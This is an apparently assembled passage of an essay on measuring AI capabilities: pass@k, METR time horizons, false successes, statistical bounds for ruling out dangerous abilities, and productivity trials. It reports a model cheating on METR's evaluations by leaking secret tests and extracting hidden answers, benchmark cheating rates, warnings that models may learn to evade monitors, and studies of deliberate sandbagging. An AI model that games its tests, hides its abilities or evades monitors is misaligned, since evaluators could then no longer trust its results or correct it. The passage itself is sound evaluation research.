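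These formulas apply to one problem at a time. For a set of problems, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Putting the average success rate into the formula can give a very different answer. The GPT-5 agent in the example succeeds half the time overall, but its pass@10 is about 67 percent, not the 99.9 percent that the formula would give for that average, because ten tries don't help on the tasks it never solves. Its pass^10 is about 33 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

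Pass@k suits claims about what someone can achieve with repeated tries when failures do little harm. An intruder with a tool that takes over a network 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of getting in within five tries, if nobody notices the failures. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed tries had no consequences there. Pass^k suits claims about work in which every failure hurts someone, such as issuing refunds. The plain success rate suits claims about what a user gets by taking the first answer.

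An AI system that usually fails can still be useful if a cheap automatic check identifies its successes. If a try costs $2 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, each success costs $20 on average, and 22 tries give a 90 percent chance of at least one. For example, a proof checker such as Lean's kernel makes an unreliable prover useful by rejecting its invalid proofs.

The check has to be very accurate, though. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the AI's success rate is 10 percent, about 31 percent of the answers that pass are wrong. At a success rate of 1 percent, about 83 percent of them are wrong.

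### Defining an ability by a minimum rate

Wang and colleagues propose a numerical definition of when a model has an ability. A problem is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least 12.5 percent of tries, or one in eight on average. It is out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3 percent, which is roughly the highest rate that would still be plausible after 128 straight failures. Problems between these limits are "transitional".

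They apply the definition to a dispute over whether *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* teaches a model new abilities or only brings out what it could already do. In this kind of training, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem only 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70 percent, the model solves the whole problem 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). By this definition the model has gained a new ability, even though it could already get each step right some of the time.

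An explicit threshold makes the dispute easier to settle, but the right threshold depends on how many tries someone can pay for. A mathematician with a proof checker and money for 1,000 tries would have a 91 percent chance of at least one success even at the old rate of 0.24 percent. A bank wouldn't trust a system that got one payment in eight right. Eight tries at 12.5 percent also leave a 34 percent chance of no success, so calling such a problem "reliably" solvable, as Wang and colleagues do, is generous. Reporting the rate is better, because each reader can then apply the minimum that suits the use.

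The rate also means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that a system could score 80 percent on a test of trivially easy problems. He prefers to report the difficulty a system can handle, such as the largest maze it solves reliably. That figure stays the same when a tester adds more easy mazes.

The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at 79 percent of monitoring tasks but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A test with 90 percent monitoring tasks and 10 percent of these coding tasks would produce a score of about 74 percent, and reversing the proportions would lower it to about 30 percent.

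### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR's *time horizon* applies Burden's idea to software, with human working time in place of the size of the maze. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. *Choose tasks.* METR uses well-specified problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
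2. *Time people.* Professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It relies on estimates for the rest.
3. *Run the agent.* It gets six runs at each task, with limits on time and text.
4. *Fit a curve.* The curve predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It is high for short tasks and falls as they get longer.
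5. *Read off the horizon.* The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents solve a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

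AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, starts with the question of what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. On METR's original set of tasks, the 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. A journalist could therefore use the same runs to report that the model handles jobs of nearly five hours or that it is dependable for less than half an hour.

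The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon because the odds of success fall slowly as tasks get longer. The odds are (H/t)ᵇ, where H is the 50 percent horizon, t is the time the task takes a human, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. For Opus 4.5, H is 289 minutes, and the chance of success reaches 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) at 27 minutes, so b is about 0.58. At that value, doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by a third.

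The 50 percent horizon is useful for comparing models because it marks the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. But even the 80 percent horizon allows too many failures for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate isn't credible. METR (2026) explains in a January note that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. If errors made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model would have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

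### How far to trust the hours

The slow decline also makes horizons imprecise. With Opus 4.5's curve, raising the success rate on tasks at the horizon from 50 to 60 percent would double the horizon. This helps explain why METR's estimate of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

The method of analysis adds more uncertainty:

- In March 2026 METR (2026) described a correction to its curve-fitting that lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.
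- 4o4-ai, a website that summarised the same note, reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking account of people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR's averages include only the successes, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

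Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. In data from 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This pattern is also a reason for caution about an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, because if success rates are nearly level in that range, a change of a few percentage points could move the horizon by many minutes.

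Measuring a time horizon also requires tasks long enough for the agent to fail. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used until late 2026. AISI reached a similar limit with its cyber tasks, because only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not measure a decline in success on longer tasks. AISI can estimate a horizon only by limiting each run to 2.5 million tokens, well below what the latest models can use. This limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do.

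### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270

In all these calculations, we assume that successes are real. A *false success* is a result that counts as a success although the system got it without using the claimed ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) found so many false successes in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't give the model a robust time horizon.

METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Among the public models that METR had tested with its standard harness, Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

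| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This gives a cautious estimate, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

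If cheating counts as success, the results measure how well Sol can get a program to accept its work. That ability is real and worrying, but it is different from the ability to do long software projects.

Discarding the runs is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend for outputs that aren't attempts at the task, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding runs can also bias the estimate upwards. If Sol cheated mainly when it couldn't solve a task, most of the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures.

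METR endorsed none of the three numbers. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A better measurement would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester should report that wording with the score.

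### A test for each kind of false success

False successes come about in several ways, and a method that catches one may miss the others.

| Source of the false success | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the answer in training | Use fresh tasks, written after training or never published | The new tasks may differ in difficulty |
| The agent finds a leaked solution while it works | Alter the task so that the leaked solution is wrong | The change may make the task harder |
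| The agent exploits the grader | Read the transcripts of its successes | The agent may conceal what it did |
| A person helped and nobody recorded it | Have outsiders repeat the test | They may inherit the same faulty tasks |

Researchers can invent fresh tasks instead of drawing them from new real-world problems. Wang and colleagues built theirs from algebraic systems with unfamiliar rules, so a model couldn't have seen the answers in training. They trained models on single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations.

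Testers who have both public and private tasks can compare results on the two. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public. According to 4o4-ai, leaving them out makes little difference for most models but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 40 percent. The drop comes from the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Memorised solutions could explain those scores, but so could real strength in that kind of work. Testing the model on new tasks of the same kind would help show which explanation is right.

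Testers can apply Harding and Sharadin's non-coincidence condition by altering a task. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that sorts customers by surname, and a finished repair is somewhere on the web. The tester can ask for sorting by postcode instead. An agent that understands the program has only slightly more work to do, while one that copies the published repair fails. If scores fall sharply after many small changes like this, the original successes probably relied on something other than the ability.

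Transcripts show how the agent reached its answer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, adds others by hand, and has several people review them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. This method works only while transcripts accurately show how models reach their answers. Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that training can accidentally teach models to evade monitors.

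Mazeika co-wrote CheatBench, which measures how often models take shortcuts. IT Brew reports cheating probabilities of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 percent for Grok. Differences of that size could change the order of a leaderboard. Two models that can each honestly solve 40 of 100 tasks would score about 47 and 87 if one cheated on 11 percent of the remaining tasks, the other cheated on 78 percent, and the cheating always worked.

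Transcripts of the agent's actions won't always show that an engineer restarted it after a bad decision or chose its best answer. An outside tester can check for this by running the same version of the system with the same instructions and budget but no engineer. The version matters, as AISI's two results for Mythos Preview illustrate. The tester's independence also matters. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

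### Graders that are wrong in both directions

A faulty grader can also fail a system that solved the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, scored by running tests on each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems (about 16 percent of the benchmark), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since OpenAI chose the 138 because models often failed them.

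The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test accepts a repair only if it uses a function name that isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem by itself will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the published repair will pass. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and reported that some of its tests reject correct work.

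Graders also count failures as successes. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. A grader that checks only the final bookings will pass such an agent whenever the bookings should stay unchanged. If another agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, including the 38 that the do-nothing agent passes, it has solved only 12 of the other 62, or 19 percent. Running a do-nothing agent first takes very little effort and shows what score an agent can get without doing any work.

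When a tester knows how often the grader makes each mistake, it is possible to correct the score. If p is the true success rate, r is the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a is the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then:

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

With a true rate of 60 percent, r at 15 percent and a at 10 percent, the observed score is 55 percent. The two errors nearly cancel out here, but a model that solves nothing would score 10 percent, and a perfect one would score 85 percent. The correction also fails when some models exploit the grader more often than others, because a then differs between models.

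Human and language-model graders can give the same work different verdicts. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of how much graders agreed beyond what chance would produce. A score based on judgment should come with such a measure.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 update in which METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including more work of this kind. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon of many hours on software tasks that a program can check is therefore poor evidence that a model can do equally long work whose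 value only an expert can judge.

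## Show that a capability is absent

METR's researchers judged none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but that doesn't prove the models can't produce a useful one. A better prompt, a bigger budget or a hundred more tries might have produced one. A single useful design would have proved the models can do the task at least once, but a failure may be due to how they were tested.

Barnett and Thiergart use this asymmetry to argue against upper bounds on capabilities. They argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited a model's best performance. More training or a better harness can turn failure into success, as a new harness did for GPT-4 Turbo in Meta's benchmark of security flaws. A model can also learn from material in its prompt. If it has partly mastered several parts of a dangerous task, testers can't easily predict whether it would learn the rest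 from the right documents.

Testers have less to show when the worry is misuse, because then only the abilities that people can bring out matter. If testers are better at this than attackers, their failure is good evidence that attackers will fail too. A developer's testers have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or a thief copies them, and a government's hackers may be better at bringing out abilities than any tester. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. They also think it doesn't help with a system that acts by itself against its developer's wishes, since such a system might use abilities that no person has brought out.

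Some inabilities follow from how a model is built. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model, which cannot process audio. Its design and training data show this without any test. But the claim holds only for the model by itself, because a harness that transcribed speech would let the system answer questions about a recording.

For most abilities, a tester has to replace "the system cannot do this" with the weaker claim that its success rate under stated conditions is below a stated figure. Repeated failures can support that weaker claim.

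### How many failures are enough

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this bound the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can tell patients that the risk is probably no more than about 3 percent, but not that it is zero.

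The approximation is poor for very small samples. Ten failures, the most that AISI could have seen from either version of Mythos Preview on one network, would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a success rate of 1 percent takes 299 consecutive failures, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

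The bound can be wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a simulation in which a program that chose its steps at random failed all 256 attempts at one kind of task, although its true chance of success was 1 in 70, or 1.43 percent. The exact 95 percent bound for 256 failures is 1.16 percent, so it would have excluded the true rate. The probability of that many failures in a row was only 2.5 percent, but a 95 percent bound can be wrong up to 5 percent of the time. Resampling the results, as AISI does with its cyber tasks, doesn't help when every attempt failed, because every resample also contains only failures.

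A small rate matters when many people can try. Kaur's calculations show how often a test would miss it, and the last column shows how often users would then succeed:

| True success rate | Chance that 520 attempts all fail | Chance that 5,000 attempts all fail | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 percent | Practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 percent | 0.7 percent | 1,000 |
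| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 percent | 60.7 percent | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 percent | 95.1 percent | 10 |

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would probably fail every attempt in a test of 5,000, but its users would still succeed about 100 times in a million attempts. The harm depends on whether users can recognise a success. An intruder knows at once when an attack on a computer has worked, but a novice who asks for a dangerous recipe 10,000 times has no easy way to pick out the one correct answer.

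The success rate worth ruling out therefore depends on the cost of an attempt. To rule out a 1 percent success rate for ports like Bun's, a tester would have to pay for 299 failed attempts at about $165,000 each, or $49 million. But hardly anyone can afford thousands of attempts at that price, so it may be enough to rule out a much higher rate, such as 30 percent, which would take nine failures.

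The attempts also have to be independent. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one of them will tend to fail on the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound from about 0.6 to 1.1 percent. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one attempt. A second attempt has to start again from the beginning.

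A bound applies only to attempts like those tested. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular collections of harmful requests, resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble real users' questions. The prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

### Turning "cannot" into a test

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a limit, such as 1 percent, and assumes that the capability's true rate of occurrence is at least that high until the results make this implausible. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the capability is absent.

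A test can be too strict to confirm a true claim. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the tester requires 299 failures in 299 attempts. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent is well under the limit but would pass only about 22 percent of the time, a figure that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) also gives. Statisticians say such a test has low *power*. If the tester allows one success, the test needs 473 attempts, but a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent then passes 92 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under the stricter test.

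A test with fewer than 299 attempts can't rule out a 1 percent success rate, even if every attempt fails. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings have too little statistical power to support the limits that their policy claims imply. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, found a similar gap in eight public test suites. Seven have enough items to rule out a 1 percent rate, but none can rule out 0.1 percent, because the largest has only 2,100 items. AdvBench, with 520 items, can at best show that the rate is below 0.57 percent. It also records whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a model that never complies may be refusing rather than unable.

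Testers may need fewer attempts if they check the evidence after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares two possible success rates after every attempt and stops when the evidence favours one strongly enough. They report that it needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the ability is absent. Suppose the tester compares success rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides them by ten. If the tester stops once the odds have grown twentyfold, 332 straight failures are enough, compared with 473 attempts in the fixed test that allows one success. A single success along the way would extend the sequential test to nearly 590 attempts.

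The tester has to set the stopping rule before the test starts. A tester who keeps running trials until 299 in a row fail will eventually get that result, even from a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time.

Testing more abilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, each at exactly the 1 percent limit, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten separate tests will wrongly clear the model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of abilities, so each of the ten tests would need 528 failures instead of 299. The Simes correction is less demanding because it ranks the results and considers them together.

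### Checking the elicitation

Repeated failures with a bad prompt show only that the prompt doesn't work. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the procedure gets a harmful result from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failure then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If the procedure instead appears to succeed on 85 percent of acceptable models, perhaps because its grader is too lenient, even five failures in a row cut the odds by less than that. Kaur says that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how well their procedures worked on them.

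In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried different methods of recovering the hidden skill without the password. Because they could measure how well each model performed with the password, they knew how much of the skill each method had missed.

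Training on good examples usually recovered the hidden skill. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. But examples from a subject in which the model had never hidden anything helped little, and poor examples left much of the skill hidden, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

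When no good demonstrations exist, testers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This also often worked, but only if the model already succeeded sometimes. One model that was imitating a very weak mathematician rarely produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward. This limitation is serious for abilities beyond any human expert's, because nobody can write demonstrations of them.

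A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation on larger models trained to hide skills more convincingly. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was hiding something. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models hid nothing, again failed. Training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less to someone who wants to know what an attacker could get from the model, since training on one demonstration could produce the ability in either case.

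Both teams warn that skills hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than skills hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a harder test model, trained to change both its internal activity and its answers when the password is missing.

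Ordinary models can have hidden skills too. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs more training to acquire it. A small open model they tested, Qwen1.5-7B, solved 8.0 percent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. They shifted its internal activity in a direction they had found in a larger model, and its score rose to 20.1 percent without further training, so a tester who relied on the first score would have badly underestimated the model. For comparison, the version its makers had trained to follow instructions scored 18.2 percent when told to reason step by step.

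Attempts to elicit a capability can go too far and teach the model the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues draw the line at prompts that effectively supply the ability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is fair, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't. This distinction matters for claims about the model, but much less for claims about misuse, because an attacker can supply the dictionary too.

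### How an inability safety case works

Developers who say that a model is too weak to be dangerous are making an *inability argument*. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out such an argument about cyberattacks.

The template starts from threats, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a non-expert might use the system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers can focus on the easiest threats, because a system that can't carry those out is very unlikely to manage harder ones. The main objection is that testers may miss a threat or misjudge which one is easiest for an AI. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological dangers that people overlook.

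Testers then choose *proxy tasks* to stand in for the real attack. For cyberattacks, the template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must break into a computer to find hidden text. But a system that fails the proxy may still succeed at the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that testers can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with an AI's help, but they can test whether the AI helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. A real attacker may also find a route that the proxy rules out.

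The developer also has to explain why the elicitation was good enough. Barnett and Thiergart would object that no amount of effort rules out a better method. A developer could partly answer this by reporting how much of a hidden skill the same methods recovered from a password-locked model. But success there wouldn't prove that the methods work equally well on the model being evaluated.

*Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the results should fall far short of the danger level, because a later harness could make the system more capable. Nobody knows how large this margin should be. Suppose a developer had decided that GPT-4 Turbo would be dangerous if it could exploit half of the flaws in Meta's benchmark. A score of 5 percent would have looked very safe, until a new harness raised it to 71 percent on the first attempt. Developers also can't rerun their tests constantly, so a margin may disappear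 before anyone checks it.

AISI accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the danger level. The developer then needs other arguments, such as evidence that its safeguards work, and may adopt a precautionary rating in the meantime. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as weak for advanced systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. They therefore work best for models that raise little concern.

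### How quickly negative claims expire

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 percent. By September, Astra had reached 62.7 percent with the like-for-like Standard harness. A statement in March that "AI can't solve these games" would have been out of date within six months, while a statement that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent under ARC Prize's conditions would still be right.

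Tests of dangerous knowledge have become just as outdated. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that models matched human experts on GPQA within a year of its release in 2023. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on its task of fixing errors in laboratory instructions. Experts with internet access scored 79 percent. OpenAI had used both tests to judge biological abilities. Once a model scores high on these tests, its developer can no longer cite them as evidence that it isn't dangerous, though a high score doesn't prove that it is.

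A claim that AI lacks a capability needs to specify the date, the system and the level of effort. For example, Buzzard held that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Whether the Riemann proof refuted this depends on whether his claim covered systems with a proof checker or only a language model working alone.

A defensible negative claim about a dangerous ability might read: "In September 2026, this version of the model, with this harness and a budget of $50 per attempt, failed all 299 independent attempts after training on 16 expert demonstrations. This rules out a success rate of 1 percent or more under these conditions, at 95 percent confidence." The tester should also list the changes that would call for a new test, such as a new model version, a better harness or a much lower price per attempt.

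## Test whether the capability holds in real use

An AI product can do well on separate tests and still produce unsound work in real use. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a law firm considering an AI research assistant. The model behind the product answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when a benchmark supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers who review the product's draft memos catch 99 percent of the invented citations. But if the product's search overlooks a controlling authority, such as a precedent that binds the court, on 20 percent of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos will have a serious defect. Both results would still be true, because the benchmark required no searching and the reviewers were checking for invented citations rather than missing authorities.

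Reynolds treats this as a problem of *projectibility*, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman for whether observed cases justify a conclusion about unobserved ones. A benchmark score can justify a conclusion about further questions written under the same rules. A conclusion about the firm's memos needs more evidence, because almost everything about the situation is different:

| | Benchmark | Review study | What the firm wants to know |
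|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model alone | The product and its reviewers | The product and its reviewers |
| Cases | Questions with texts supplied | A set of routine requests | The requests the firm will receive |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt and scoring | A written review instruction | The firm's own database and procedure |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Invented citations caught | Memos without serious defects |
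| Period | The day of the test | The weeks of the study | The coming months |

Calling all of this "legal work" hides the differences. Reynolds suggests filling in these five fields for every study in an argument and finding separate evidence wherever one study's entry doesn't match the next study's.

Combining two results can give a wrong prediction even when all the fields match. Suppose a high-scoring system writes 5 defective memos in 100 and a low-scoring one writes 45. Reviewers catch 45 of these 50, or 90 percent. Applying that average to each system predicts that reviewers will miss 0.5 defective memos from the high scorer and 4.5 from the low scorer. But the low scorer mostly invents citations, which are easy to spot, so reviewers catch 44 of its 45 defective memos. The high scorer mostly leaves out authorities, and they catch only 1 of its 5. Reviewers therefore miss 4 from the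 high scorer and 1 from the low scorer. The prediction was wrong because it used the average catch rate instead of each system's own rate.

The firm can avoid the whole chain by testing reviewed memos on its own requests. In an invented example, Reynolds tests 200 requests of each of two types and sets a limit of 3 percent for serious defects. On questions about termination clauses, 1 of the 200 reviewed memos has a serious defect. The 95 percent upper bound is 2.35 percent, which is under the limit, so the firm can go ahead with these requests. On questions about notice periods, 18 memos have serious defects, and the lower bound is 5.9 percent, which is over the limit. These results would answer the firm's question, but they wouldn't show that the model is good at legal reasoning or that the benchmark predicts anything.

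Some vendors have skipped this step. Reynolds cites a study of legal research tools that companies had advertised as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools search trusted databases. In the study, products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested AI tools on work that people were going to do anyway. Sixteen programmers, who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, listed 246 tasks of about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Without random assignment, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, which would have made it look more useful than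 it was.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent. A company that surveys its staff about how much time AI saves them could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

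The slowdown itself is less certain, since the 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 39 percent. It also applies to a particular setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. The programmers already knew the projects very well, but only 44 percent had used Cursor, the main AI tool, before. Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't imply that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

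METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced task times by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more.

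METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5 minutes on eight of them and 50 minutes on the other two. If she holds back those two, her measured saving is 8 percent, compared with 23 percent across all ten. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people drop out. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

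For these reasons, METR thinks the tools probably save more time than it estimated. In a progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models. That is plausible, but METR also relied on conversations with the programmers, and programmers' impressions in the first trial were off by about 39 percentage points. Their refusal to work without AI is good evidence that they like the tools, but much weaker evidence of how much faster the tools make them.

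### Passing the tests and satisfying an expert

During the first trial, leading models could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a slowdown seemed surprising. One explanation is that code can pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough to use. To test this, METR (2026) asked four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from the benchmark. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers weren't told who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

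Experts are inconsistent too. METR also gave the maintainers 47 solutions that people had written and the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with about 35 points without it.

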